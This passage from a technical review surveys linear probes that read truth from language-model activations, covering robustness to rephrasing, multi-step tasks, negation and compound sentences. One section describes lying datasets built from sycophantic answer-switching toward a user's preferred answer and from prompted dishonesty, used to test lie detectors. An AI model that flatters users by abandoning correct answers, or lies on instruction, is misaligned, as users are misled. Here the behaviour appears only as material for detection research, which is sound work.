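A probe might also fail when a familiar fact is phrased in an unfamiliar way. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* alters statements and question–answer pairs by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, inserting a negation, reordering the words to sound like Yoda, or translating them into French or Spanish. It then trains a new probe on each altered set and tests it on held-out items from the same set. This measures whether any probe of that type can still separate true from false, rather than whether a probe transfers. The result limits how well a transferred probe could do.

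The measure of unfamiliarity is perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) )

The sum runs over the N tokens uᵢ of the text. If the model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if both tokens had a probability of 1/4.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, across four model families. The decline was steepest for MMLU questions. It also appeared among questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form, so missing knowledge can't fully explain it.

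The paper concludes that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to surface form, but another of its results makes this less certain. When the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true, its answers deteriorated faster than the linear probe's, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43. The model may not understand a sentence full of typing errors, in which case there is no judgement of truth for a probe to find.

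Milder changes of style seem to do less damage. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that changing the register, roughly the level of formality, leaves the truth direction for medical questions largely intact. Negation and switching to another set of questions caused real failures.

### Tasks that need several steps

Exam questions differ from simple statements in topic, wording and difficulty, so when a truth direction fails on them, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty with fewer other changes. All their factual tasks use the same knowledge about where cities are, and their arithmetic tasks differ only in the number of operations.

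| Task | What it takes to check a statement | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts and a conjunction | Two F0 statements joined by "both" and "and" |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | The same form with a list of five |
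| F5 | Two counts over six cities | The same form with two countries and a list of six |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. False sums are wrong by at most 10, so that a rough estimate isn't enough to identify them. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The figures below are for layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B unless noted.

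A probe trained on F0 transferred well to F1, F2 and F3. Although F3's wording suggests counting, it probably requires none, because one can check the example by asking whether both cities are in France. That shortcut doesn't work on F4, where transfer dropped sharply. Even a probe trained on F3 reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4.

Part of this fall occurs even without transfer. A probe trained and tested on F4 reached 0.82, compared with almost 1 for a probe trained and tested on F3, so truth is harder for any linear probe to read on F4. The further drop from 0.82 to 0.57 occurs because the F3 direction is the wrong one for F4. Poulis and colleagues also tried lists of three and four cities. Probes trained and tested on the same task did worse as soon as the list had three cities, and their performance changed little after that, which suggests that the obstacle is counting more than the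 length of the list.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on A1 did well on other A1 statements, worse on A2 and worse still on A3. Even probes trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3. Transfer to counting tasks was limited in all four models.

It is unclear how far this counts against a general truth direction, because the study did not examine the models' own answers. If a model can't count the German cities in a list without writing out the steps, it has not worked out whether the statement is true by the final full stop, so no probe could find the answer there. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the statements' length, as well as their difficulty, could contribute to the decline. They also probed only the last token's activations, and their largest model has 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models or for models that reason at length before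 they answer.

### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement without being asked whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They trained new probes on the last token of the prompt.

For F0, F1 and F2, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones in many layers. Different wordings of a request for a judgement, however, produced directions close to one another. A probe fitted to plain statements could also do much worse on the same statements once the prompt included a question about them, particularly in certain layers.

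The prompt improved some transfers. It raised the average for a probe trained on single sums (A1) from 0.96 to 1.0 on the three simplest factual tasks. Probes trained on two-step sums (A2) transferred weakly to those tasks without the prompt but reached 0.96 with it. Counting tasks remained difficult regardless of the prompt. In the Gemma models, the prompt instead improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simpler factual ones.

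The gain in transfer apparently requires both the question and the cue to answer it. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question gave directions close to those for plain statements. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with a meaningless phrase, or with an instruction to read the sentence, shifted the directions somewhat without the same gain in transfer. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon changed little.

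The transfer may be better at "Answer:" because the model is preparing to produce a word such as "yes" or "no" there, though the study doesn't test this. A probe at that position could be detecting the coming answer, which would look much the same for a statement about a sum as for one about a city. If so, the better transfer is evidence that the model represents its answers in a common format, and weaker evidence of how it represents a statement it hasn't been asked to judge.

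### Directions of different generality

By early 2026, researchers had evidence that some probes transferred between unrelated topics and others failed between similar-looking tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both results are right because a model contains many truth directions. Some work across all domains, some across a few, and some in only one.

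They assembled statements expressing five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as an inference from "A implies B" and "B implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the text describes an action and then says that it is or isn't wrong

They added two sets about lying. For the sycophantic set, they first recorded the model's answers to science exam questions. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, that answer counted as a lie. For the expectation-inverted set, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement counted as the lie because it went against the user's request.

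In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on the two lying sets, and a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them.

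The failures on lying come partly from how the data are labelled. On the expectation-inverted set, a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly, regardless of the instruction, would have an AUROC of 0, because every true statement there is labelled "lie". Sycophantic answers are a fairer test of whether a probe detects the model's "real" beliefs, but that label too depends on the model's earlier answer and not on the facts.

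Training as an assistant seems to have widened the gap. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophantic set in the base version of the 70B model, and 0.62 in the assistant version. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59.

### Why ordinary cosines mislead

Ying and colleagues also examined the argument that low cosines between probes show separate truth directions. An ordinary cosine weights every part of the activation space equally, although activations hardly vary along most of it. In the 70B model, an activation has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in the study's data lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the rest of the space and still classify everything the same way.

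Their alternative weights the comparison by how much the test activations vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

In this formula, Σ is the covariance of all the test activations, true and false together. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The probes' ordinary cosine is (1 − 100) / 101 = −0.98, so they appear to be opposites, but their weighted cosine is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98. They rank statements almost identically on these data because their weights differ only on the second number, which barely changes.

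Across pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

That near-perfect fit is less remarkable than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe was trained for those statements and classifies them well, another probe whose scores closely match must also do well. The measure can't be used to predict transfer to a domain without labels, because it requires a probe already fitted there. But it undermines any argument that infers separate representations of truth from low ordinary cosines alone. This objection applies to the cosines reported by Azizian and colleagues, but not to the drops in performance they measured.

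### What failed transfer and joint training can show

A failed transfer shows only that one particular probe does not work in the new domain, and another direction may still work. In the number comparisons above, the "larger than" probe gave exactly the wrong answers on "smaller than" statements, although the direction (2, 0) worked for both. A probe fitted to a single domain can pick up any feature that correlates with truth there, so it usually combines general and local features. If the local part is strong and its relation to truth reverses in another domain, it can outweigh the general part.

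For the same reason, Ying and colleagues treat their jointly trained probe as evidence that general directions exist. But success after joint training is weaker evidence than success in an unseen domain, because a jointly trained probe can succeed even if the domains share no feature. Suppose truth appears only in the first number of an activation for statements about cities and only in the second for sums, and the other number stays near zero. A probe with weights (1, 1) would then classify both kinds perfectly. If truth in a third domain appeared only in a third number, the same probe would perform at chance there.

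Something like this may happen in real models. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their tasks, it performed about as well as a probe made by adding the seven separate directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones, partly because steering with the general direction did not make answers more truthful.

They tried to separate general directions from domain-specific ones by training a probe on all domains, deleting its direction from the activations, training another on what remained, and repeating the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about concealing insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across domains. After the shared directions were removed, probes trained on individual domains were still accurate on their own domain but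 close to chance on others. This is good evidence that some directions are domain-specific. The evidence for general directions is weaker, because each one was fitted with labels from every domain it was tested on.

The transfers among the five kinds of truth avoid that problem because each probe was trained on only one kind. They are probably the study's best evidence for a shared direction, but a language model wrote four of the five sets, including the false versions of its claims. Habits of phrasing could therefore carry over between sets, and a wording-only baseline like the one used for the number comparisons would help show how much they matter.

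Probes for whether an answer is correct have had mixed results on unseen tasks. Azizian and colleagues measured drops in performance, but Ying and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by Liu and colleagues (2024). In that study, probes trained on a single data set lost about 25% in accuracy on new data sets, but probes trained on more than 40 varied data sets transferred well to other tasks.

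## Negated sentences

Negation is the simplest way to embed one sentence in another. "Paris is not in France" contains the claim that Paris is in France, and "not" reverses its truth value. To represent whether the whole sentence is true, a model has to combine the truth value of the embedded claim with whether the sentence negates it. A probe trained on affirmative statements may detect only the truth value of the embedded claim. Testing the probe on negated statements reveals this mistake, because a negated statement and the claim embedded in it always have opposite truth values.

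### Probes that fail on negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes on the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b, reading the activation at the last word before the full stop. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about a seventh. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on affirmative statements about all the topics, including the test topic, and on negated statements about a topic not used in the test. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

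| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated companies | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
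| Negated companies | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated facts | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

A probe with an accuracy of 0.82 on facts would have an accuracy of about 0.18 on their negations if it ignored "not" altogether. These probes fell only to about 0.4, so the inversion is partial. A uniform shift in the scores can't explain this drop, because if "not" merely lowered every score, the probe would classify all the negated statements as false and be right about half the time.

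The rows with added negations are more surprising, because those probes had seen the affirmative version of every statement in the test. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not more widely. The mix of training data may also have contributed. It had 550 negated statements about companies and about 16,000 affirmative statements, so a probe could classify almost all of it correctly while doing badly on negations.

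Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, on pairs of affirmative statements and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score for this method is 50%, because either end of the direction can count as "true".

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
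|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Half of the statements of each kind were true, so a probe that tracked truth would have averages near 0.5 in both of the last two columns. In layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to tell sentences with "not" from sentences without it. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by centring the two kinds of text separately, and Levinstein and Herrmann did the same. After centring, any weighted sum of the numbers has the same average for both kinds. But the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units, and such a network can use differences that remain after centring, such as differences in how the numbers vary together. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with the other versions they tried.

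### Two directions instead of one

The supervised failures leave open whether the models lacked a truth direction for negated statements or the probes had found the wrong one. Bürger and colleagues argued for the second. In their account, true and false statements separate within a plane, and two directions span it. One direction, t_G, tracks truth in general. The other, t_P, tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. An activation is then roughly

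a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The four combinations of τ and p give four typical activations. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same coding in its own version of the method.

| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
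| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | μ + t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 | μ − t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 | μ + t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | μ − t_G + t_P |

The second direction, t_P, tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not". The column for τp shows this by grouping the two sentences about France together and the two about Italy together. Researchers often call t_P the polarity direction, which is misleading because a direction for polarity alone would separate the first two rows from the last two.

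To find t_G, researchers centre the activations and then look for the vectors that best reproduce them from the labels. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this method because the result does not depend on a setting that the researcher has to choose, such as the penalty on large weights in logistic regression. When the four kinds of statement are equally common, the fit reduces to simple averages. Let D_A be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and let D_N be the same difference for negated statements. From the table, D_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and D_N = 2(t_G − t_P), so

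t_G = (D_A + D_N) / 4 and t_P = (D_A − D_N) / 4

Negated sentences may also have scores that differ from those of affirmative ones by a constant amount, whether the sentences are true or false. This difference can't change the AUROC within either kind, but it can cause errors when a single cut-off is used for both. Bürger and colleagues' classifier therefore combines the score along t_G with a separate measure of polarity, which in effect lets it use a different cut-off for negated sentences.

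### When an affirmative probe inverts

The equation predicts how a probe trained only on affirmative statements will behave on negated ones. The difference-of-means direction for affirmative statements is

θ = 2(t_G + t_P)

On negated statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for true negated statements therefore exceeds its average for false ones by

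2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the result depends only on the lengths of the two directions, not on the angle between them. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If t_G is longer, it ranks them correctly, and if the lengths are equal, it cannot distinguish them.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, with t_G along the first and t_P along the second, and that μ is zero. The AUROCs in the table assume that each coordinate also varies randomly between statements, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

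| | t_P longer | Equal | t_G longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_G | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| t_P | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Probe direction θ | (2, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Score, true affirmative | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Score, false affirmative | −10 | −16 | −10 |
| Score, true negated | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| Score, false negated | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| AUROC, affirmative | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| AUROC, negated | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

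In the first column, for example, a true negated statement has the activation (1, −2), so its score is (2 × 1) + (4 × −2) = −6. The three probes perform almost equally well on affirmative statements, and that performance can't be used to predict which of them will also work on negated statements. Yet in all three columns, the first number of the activation is enough to separate true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. The earlier example with "larger than" and "smaller than" statements has the same structure, with lengths of 1 and 3.

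Training on both kinds in equal numbers makes t_P cancel out of the difference of means, which leaves 2t_G. A few negated statements hardly help. If they make up a fraction f of the training data, and each kind is half true, the direction becomes

θ = 2[t_G + (1 − 2f) t_P]

In Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment, f was about 0.03, which would leave 93% of t_P in place. Their probes were neural networks and did not have to weight the examples this way, which may be why accuracy rose as much as it did.

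The equation also implies that contrast-consistent search should have worked. A statement and its negation have the same component along t_P and opposite components along t_G. A probe that relied on t_P would give both the same probability, which the consistency penalty rules out. A linear probe could satisfy both penalties by following t_G and ignoring t_P. The method's failure on LLaMA 30b therefore suggests that t_G was weak in those layers, or that the presence of "not" was easier for the network to use.

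For logistic regression the prediction changes slightly. That method approximates the covariance-corrected probe, whose separation on negated statements is proportional to

t_Gᵀ Σ⁻¹ t_G − t_Pᵀ Σ⁻¹ t_P

Each direction now gets less weight if activations scatter widely along it. A logistic probe could therefore succeed on negated statements even when t_P is somewhat longer than t_G, as long as activations scatter more along t_P.

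*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports the quantities needed to check the basic prediction in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appears in all four forms, and the scores are for facts not used in the fitting. In layer 14, the direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between D_A and D_N was −0.415. Since D_A · D_N = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), a negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G, and the equation therefore predicts an inverted probe. If D_A and D_N have equal lengths, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. The general direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements, so layer 14 did contain a single direction that works for them.

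Vicidomini had chosen layer 14 using only the affirmative statements, and nothing in those results would have revealed the problem.

The same study shows a risk for methods that rely on the largest difference between true and false statements. Vicidomini computed the direction along which true and false sentences in a pair differ most, using both affirmative and negated pairs. In layer 15 this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. The equation predicts this too, because the differences within pairs are 2(t_G + t_P) or 2(t_G − t_P), up to sign. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the largest variation is therefore along the longer of the two.

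### How the balance changes from layer to layer

Poulis and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are a stronger test because the balance between the two directions changes within one model. Their probes for plain statements about cities gave inverted results on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but worked on both kinds in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along t_G and t_P in each layer.

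| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | Predicted result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.38 | About 0.1 | Inverted |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 | Chance |
| 16 | Falling | Larger than t_P's | Correct |

If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, t_P was about twice as long as t_G in layer 7, much like the first column of the worked example, and the probes were inverted there. Layer 12, where the equation predicts a score near chance, lies between the inverted layers and those with good transfer. The match can only be approximate, because the probes used logistic regression and the shares of variance are a stand-in for squared lengths. Still, the equation correctly predicts both the early inversion and the later recovery, neither of which would be predicted by an account with a single fixed truth direction.

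The equation also explains why Marks and Tegmark saw the directions for affirmative and negated statements go from opposed to perpendicular to aligned in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions are opposed when t_P is longer than t_G, perpendicular when the two are equally long, and aligned when t_G is longer.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) note in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that Bürger and colleagues based their account on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues studied a slightly later model, in which the two directions account for equal shares at layer 12. They therefore regard the plane as a transitional stage rather than a universal property of truth directions.

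Poulis and colleagues' results are compatible with Bürger and colleagues' equation but undermine the idea that a model stores truth in a fixed two-part format. The equation can describe every layer if the lengths of t_G and t_P are allowed to vary, including layers where t_P has almost vanished. Poulis and colleagues even recover the two directions in the expected layer. But layer 7 viewed alone looks like it has a single direction that reverses under negation, while the middle layers can be described almost without t_P.

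The two directions account for only part of the truth-related variance, about half in layer 7 and two-thirds in layer 12 if they are close to perpendicular. The rest could include directions specific to particular facts or wordings, which the equation does not include.

The choice of layer therefore matters even more for negation than for other kinds of transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* chooses a layer using a variance ratio, which peaked at layer 12 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the base version changes across layers in the same way as the instruction-tuned one, this method selects a layer where a probe trained on affirmative statements is least predictable on negated ones. At that layer, small differences between topics could determine whether t_G or t_P is longer.

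### More capable models and further training

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's interpretation for a different reason. They suspected that the failures came from the language model rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts, using eight models of increasing general ability.

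| Models | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* counts an AUROC above 0.5 as a success. This is a lenient standard for a lie detector, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass and still misorder 45% of the pairs. It also treats 0.05, a strongly reversed score, as the same kind of failure as 0.49. But the threshold is a good choice for comparing t_G with t_P. With a difference-of-means probe, the AUROC exceeds 0.5 when t_G is longer than t_P, so the table can be read as a count of the topics on which general truth had become the stronger signal.

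The trend with capability is plausible, but the study used only one layer per model, which was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 of 80 in the two 70-billion-parameter models. The balance changes quickly with depth, so a weaker model might reach the same arrangement a few layers later. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for affirmative and negated statements align deep inside LLaMA-2-13B, which supports this possibility. Llama-2-7B's failure on all six topics at about 40% of its depth doesn't prove that it never represents the truth of negated statements.

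Delay alone doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they read the last few layers of a much larger model. Their choice of layers may be part of the explanation, because a model's final layers mainly predict the next word and may hold less information about truth than earlier ones. Their statements may also have contributed, since they were more varied than "The city of Paris is not in Italy" and included facts that LLaMA 30b may not have known.

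Bao and colleagues' comparison also does not show whether the improvement comes from size, better initial training or the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Laubrock isolates the effect of this later training by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. In November 2026 he reported that in two base models, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements ranked false negated statements above true ones. A probe trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly. Both models therefore contained the information, but along a different direction from the one that works for simple statements.

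Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, corrected the sign of the simple-statement probe's separation on negated statements. Laubrock measures separation with d′, the distance between the average scores of true and false statements in units of their standard deviation. It is 0 at chance and negative when false statements score higher than true ones. After fine-tuning, d′ was +0.69 in one model and +3.05 in the other. If the scores are bell-shaped, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98, so the correction was modest in the first model and nearly complete in the second.

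The two-direction equation accounts for this combination. A probe trained on negated statements points along t_G − t_P and works whichever of the two directions is longer. If fine-tuning strengthens t_G relative to t_P, it could therefore reverse the affirmative probe's performance and leave the negated probe's unchanged. Laubrock did not fit the two directions, so this explanation is an interpretation. He also read the activations at the end of a prompt for a judgement, whereas Poulis and colleagues mostly read them at the statement's full stop. The reversal in the base models may have arisen while they were computing an answer.

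Laubrock's experiments to locate the change support the same conclusion. He combined the lower layers of a base model with the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and also copied internal states from one to the other. The weights responsible for better answers about negated statements were in the middle layers. From about halfway through the models, the improvement came from the positions after the statement, which contain the question and the cue for the answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself contributed in all four models he traced, but strongly in only one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a change in how the models use the representation of a negated statement when they answer, and less from a change in the representation itself.

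### Whether the early direction encodes truth

The early probes separate statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" almost perfectly. Poulis and colleagues describe these probes as capturing surface features such as polarity, but a direction that encoded only polarity would give both sentences the same score. The probes must detect something that differs between the two sentences and that adding "not" doesn't change. Candidates include the truth of the embedded claim and the association between Paris and France.

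The model would have to combine either one with "not" to represent the truth of the whole sentence, and no weighted sum can do this. Let m be +1 if the embedded claim is true and −1 if it is false, so that τ = mp. Any score built from m and p separately has the form αm + βp + c.

| m | p | Whole sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | True | α + β + c |
| −1 | −1 | True | −α − β + c |
| −1 | +1 | False | −α + β + c |
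| +1 | −1 | False | α − β + c |

The two true rows have the same average score, c, as the two false rows, so no choice of weights can put all true sentences above all false ones. A linear probe can succeed on both affirmative and negated sentences only if the model has already multiplied the two signals, or done something equivalent. The growth of t_G between layers 7 and 16 is therefore evidence that the model combines "not" with the embedded claim in those layers. Probes can't show whether the model's answers depend on the combined result, because that is a causal question.

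*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) suggests that models also represent "not" early. It compares the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of a phrase with and without "not" in front. A consistent direction separating the two begins to appear in the early layers, and a single line separates them fairly well by layer 11. The paper also finds that later layers play little role in negation. These phrases are not statements about cities, so the exact layers may differ for those statements, but the timing is consistent with a model that first represents the claim and the "not" and then combines them.

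The experiments on cities can't determine what the first ingredient is, because their true statements always pair a city with its own country and their false ones pair it with a country that has no particular connection to it. A probe for truth and a probe for association would therefore give the same scores. False claims made of closely associated words would distinguish the two probes. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false although its words often occur together, and "France is in Paris" contains the same names as a true sentence. If an early probe scored these claims high, it would be tracking association.

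Two other findings by Poulis and colleagues suggest association but don't establish it. First, in early layers where probes can already tell true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly, they can't do the same for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". This could be because the model recognises familiar pairs of names, which takes little computation, but a real truth signal would give the same pattern if the model hadn't finished the sum yet. Second, probes for simple facts point in quite different directions in early and late layers, with a sharp change in the middle of the model. If the model formed a single truth representation early and kept it, the directions would more likely be similar throughout, although a model could also move the same information from one direction to another.

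If t_P tracks the truth of the embedded claim, a probe can detect whether part of a sentence is true even when the whole sentence has the opposite truth value, as in "Paris is not in France". If t_P tracks association between names, the model may link two names without representing any claim about them.

t_G is similarly ambiguous. Every sentence in these experiments contains at most one "not", so a direction could separate true from false statements by combining the truth of the embedded claim with whether "not" occurs. "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" would test this, because its two negations cancel and the sentence is true. A direction for the truth of the whole sentence should score it high, while one that combines the embedded claim with whether "not" occurs should score it low.

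## Sentences joined by "and" and "or"

Negation involves the truth of one claim, but a sentence joined by "and" or "or" requires a model to combine the truth of two, by a rule that depends on the connecting word. Probes trained on atomic statements do transfer to these compounds, usually better for "and" than for "or". This is weaker evidence than it seems that models apply those rules, because a score that just adds up the truth of the two claims would also rank every true compound above every false one of the same kind.

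### Transfer from single statements

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated statements about six topics, then tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". The training set covered all the facts in the compounds. On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 for both operators, which the paper again counted as success. Scores were notably lower for "or" than for "and" on animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Probes on Mistral-7B also transferred to both operators, and probes generally scored higher on more capable models.

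The paper suggests that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret. The ambiguity of "or" probably doesn't explain this result. People often use "or" to mean "one or the other but not both", but that reading changes whether a disjunction is true only when both clauses are true, and here at most one probably can be. The disjunctions come from Bürger and colleagues' data, where the second clause had a pronoun as its subject until Bao and colleagues wrote the subject out in full. The pronoun implies that both clauses were about the same thing, and a chemical element has only one symbol.

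The choice of layer may also explain the gap. All the Llama-3.1-8B scores come from layer 12, and Marks and Tegmark found that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers of LLaMA-2-13B than simpler statements do. If disjunctions separate even later, using a deeper layer might close the gap.

Poulis and colleagues tested "and" but not "or". Their probes for single statements about cities transferred well to conjunctions in all four models, whether or not the models were prompted for a judgement. The signal in conjunctions was also strong at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the direction fitted to them accounted for 29% of the variance in their activations, compared with 17% for single statements.

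Models' own answers show the same order of difficulty. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) cites tests by Junias and Pacheco in which models judged compound answer options. They did best on "and" and worse on "or", and their performance collapsed on negated compounds. The paper's method asks a model for evidence about each part, then uses a separate program to combine it. This helped most with the operators that models otherwise handled worst, so the models seem to have had usable information about the parts but failed to combine it. A probe that succeeds on compound sentences in such a model might be reading only the parts.

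### Two earlier forum studies

Two informal studies posted on online forums had already found "or" harder than "and". One applied contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each compound joined two answers to the same question. With "and", for example, the test was whether the correct answer would be both of them. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sets where about half of the items of each kind are correct.

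| Model | Test items | Search, trained on single answers | Search, trained on the same kind of item | Logistic regression, same kind | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Single answers | 75.9 | 75.9 | 97.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | "And" | 74.8 | 61.7 | 97.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | "Or" | 63.8 | 61.5 | 97.2 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Single answers | 75.9 | 75.9 | 97.7 | 65.4 |
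| Llama 3 70B | "And" | 75.0 | 75.2 | 97.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | "Or" | 61.0 | 60.0 | 96.9 | 55.1 |

Random directions beat 50% probably because either end of a direction can count as "true". On Llama 2, the search trained on conjunctions did little better than a random direction, and its accuracy varied by about 7 points between runs. But the search trained on single answers was almost as accurate on conjunctions as on single answers. The failure therefore came more from what the method found in the compound training texts than from the model. Logistic regression confirms that the activations separated correct from incorrect compounds, for both "and" and "or".

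The study's author blamed the poor results for "or" on its two readings, and proposed adding the rules for compounds to the method's loss:

"and" penalty = [p(A and B) − p(A) p(B)]²

"or" penalty = [p(A or B) − p(A) − p(B) + p(A) p(B)]²

A probe that gave A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8 would avoid both penalties by giving "A and B" 0.72 and "A or B" 0.98. These formulas assume that A and B are independent, which is doubtful for two answers to the same question.

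The other study trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 training sets, and compared how well they transferred. Probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions about cities transferred unusually well, but those trained on the disjunctions did not. Marks had no firm explanation for the conjunctions' success, but suggested that they might help to separate truth from correct recall of a fact. Marks also said that the disjunctions had never transferred well to or from the other sets, for unknown reasons.

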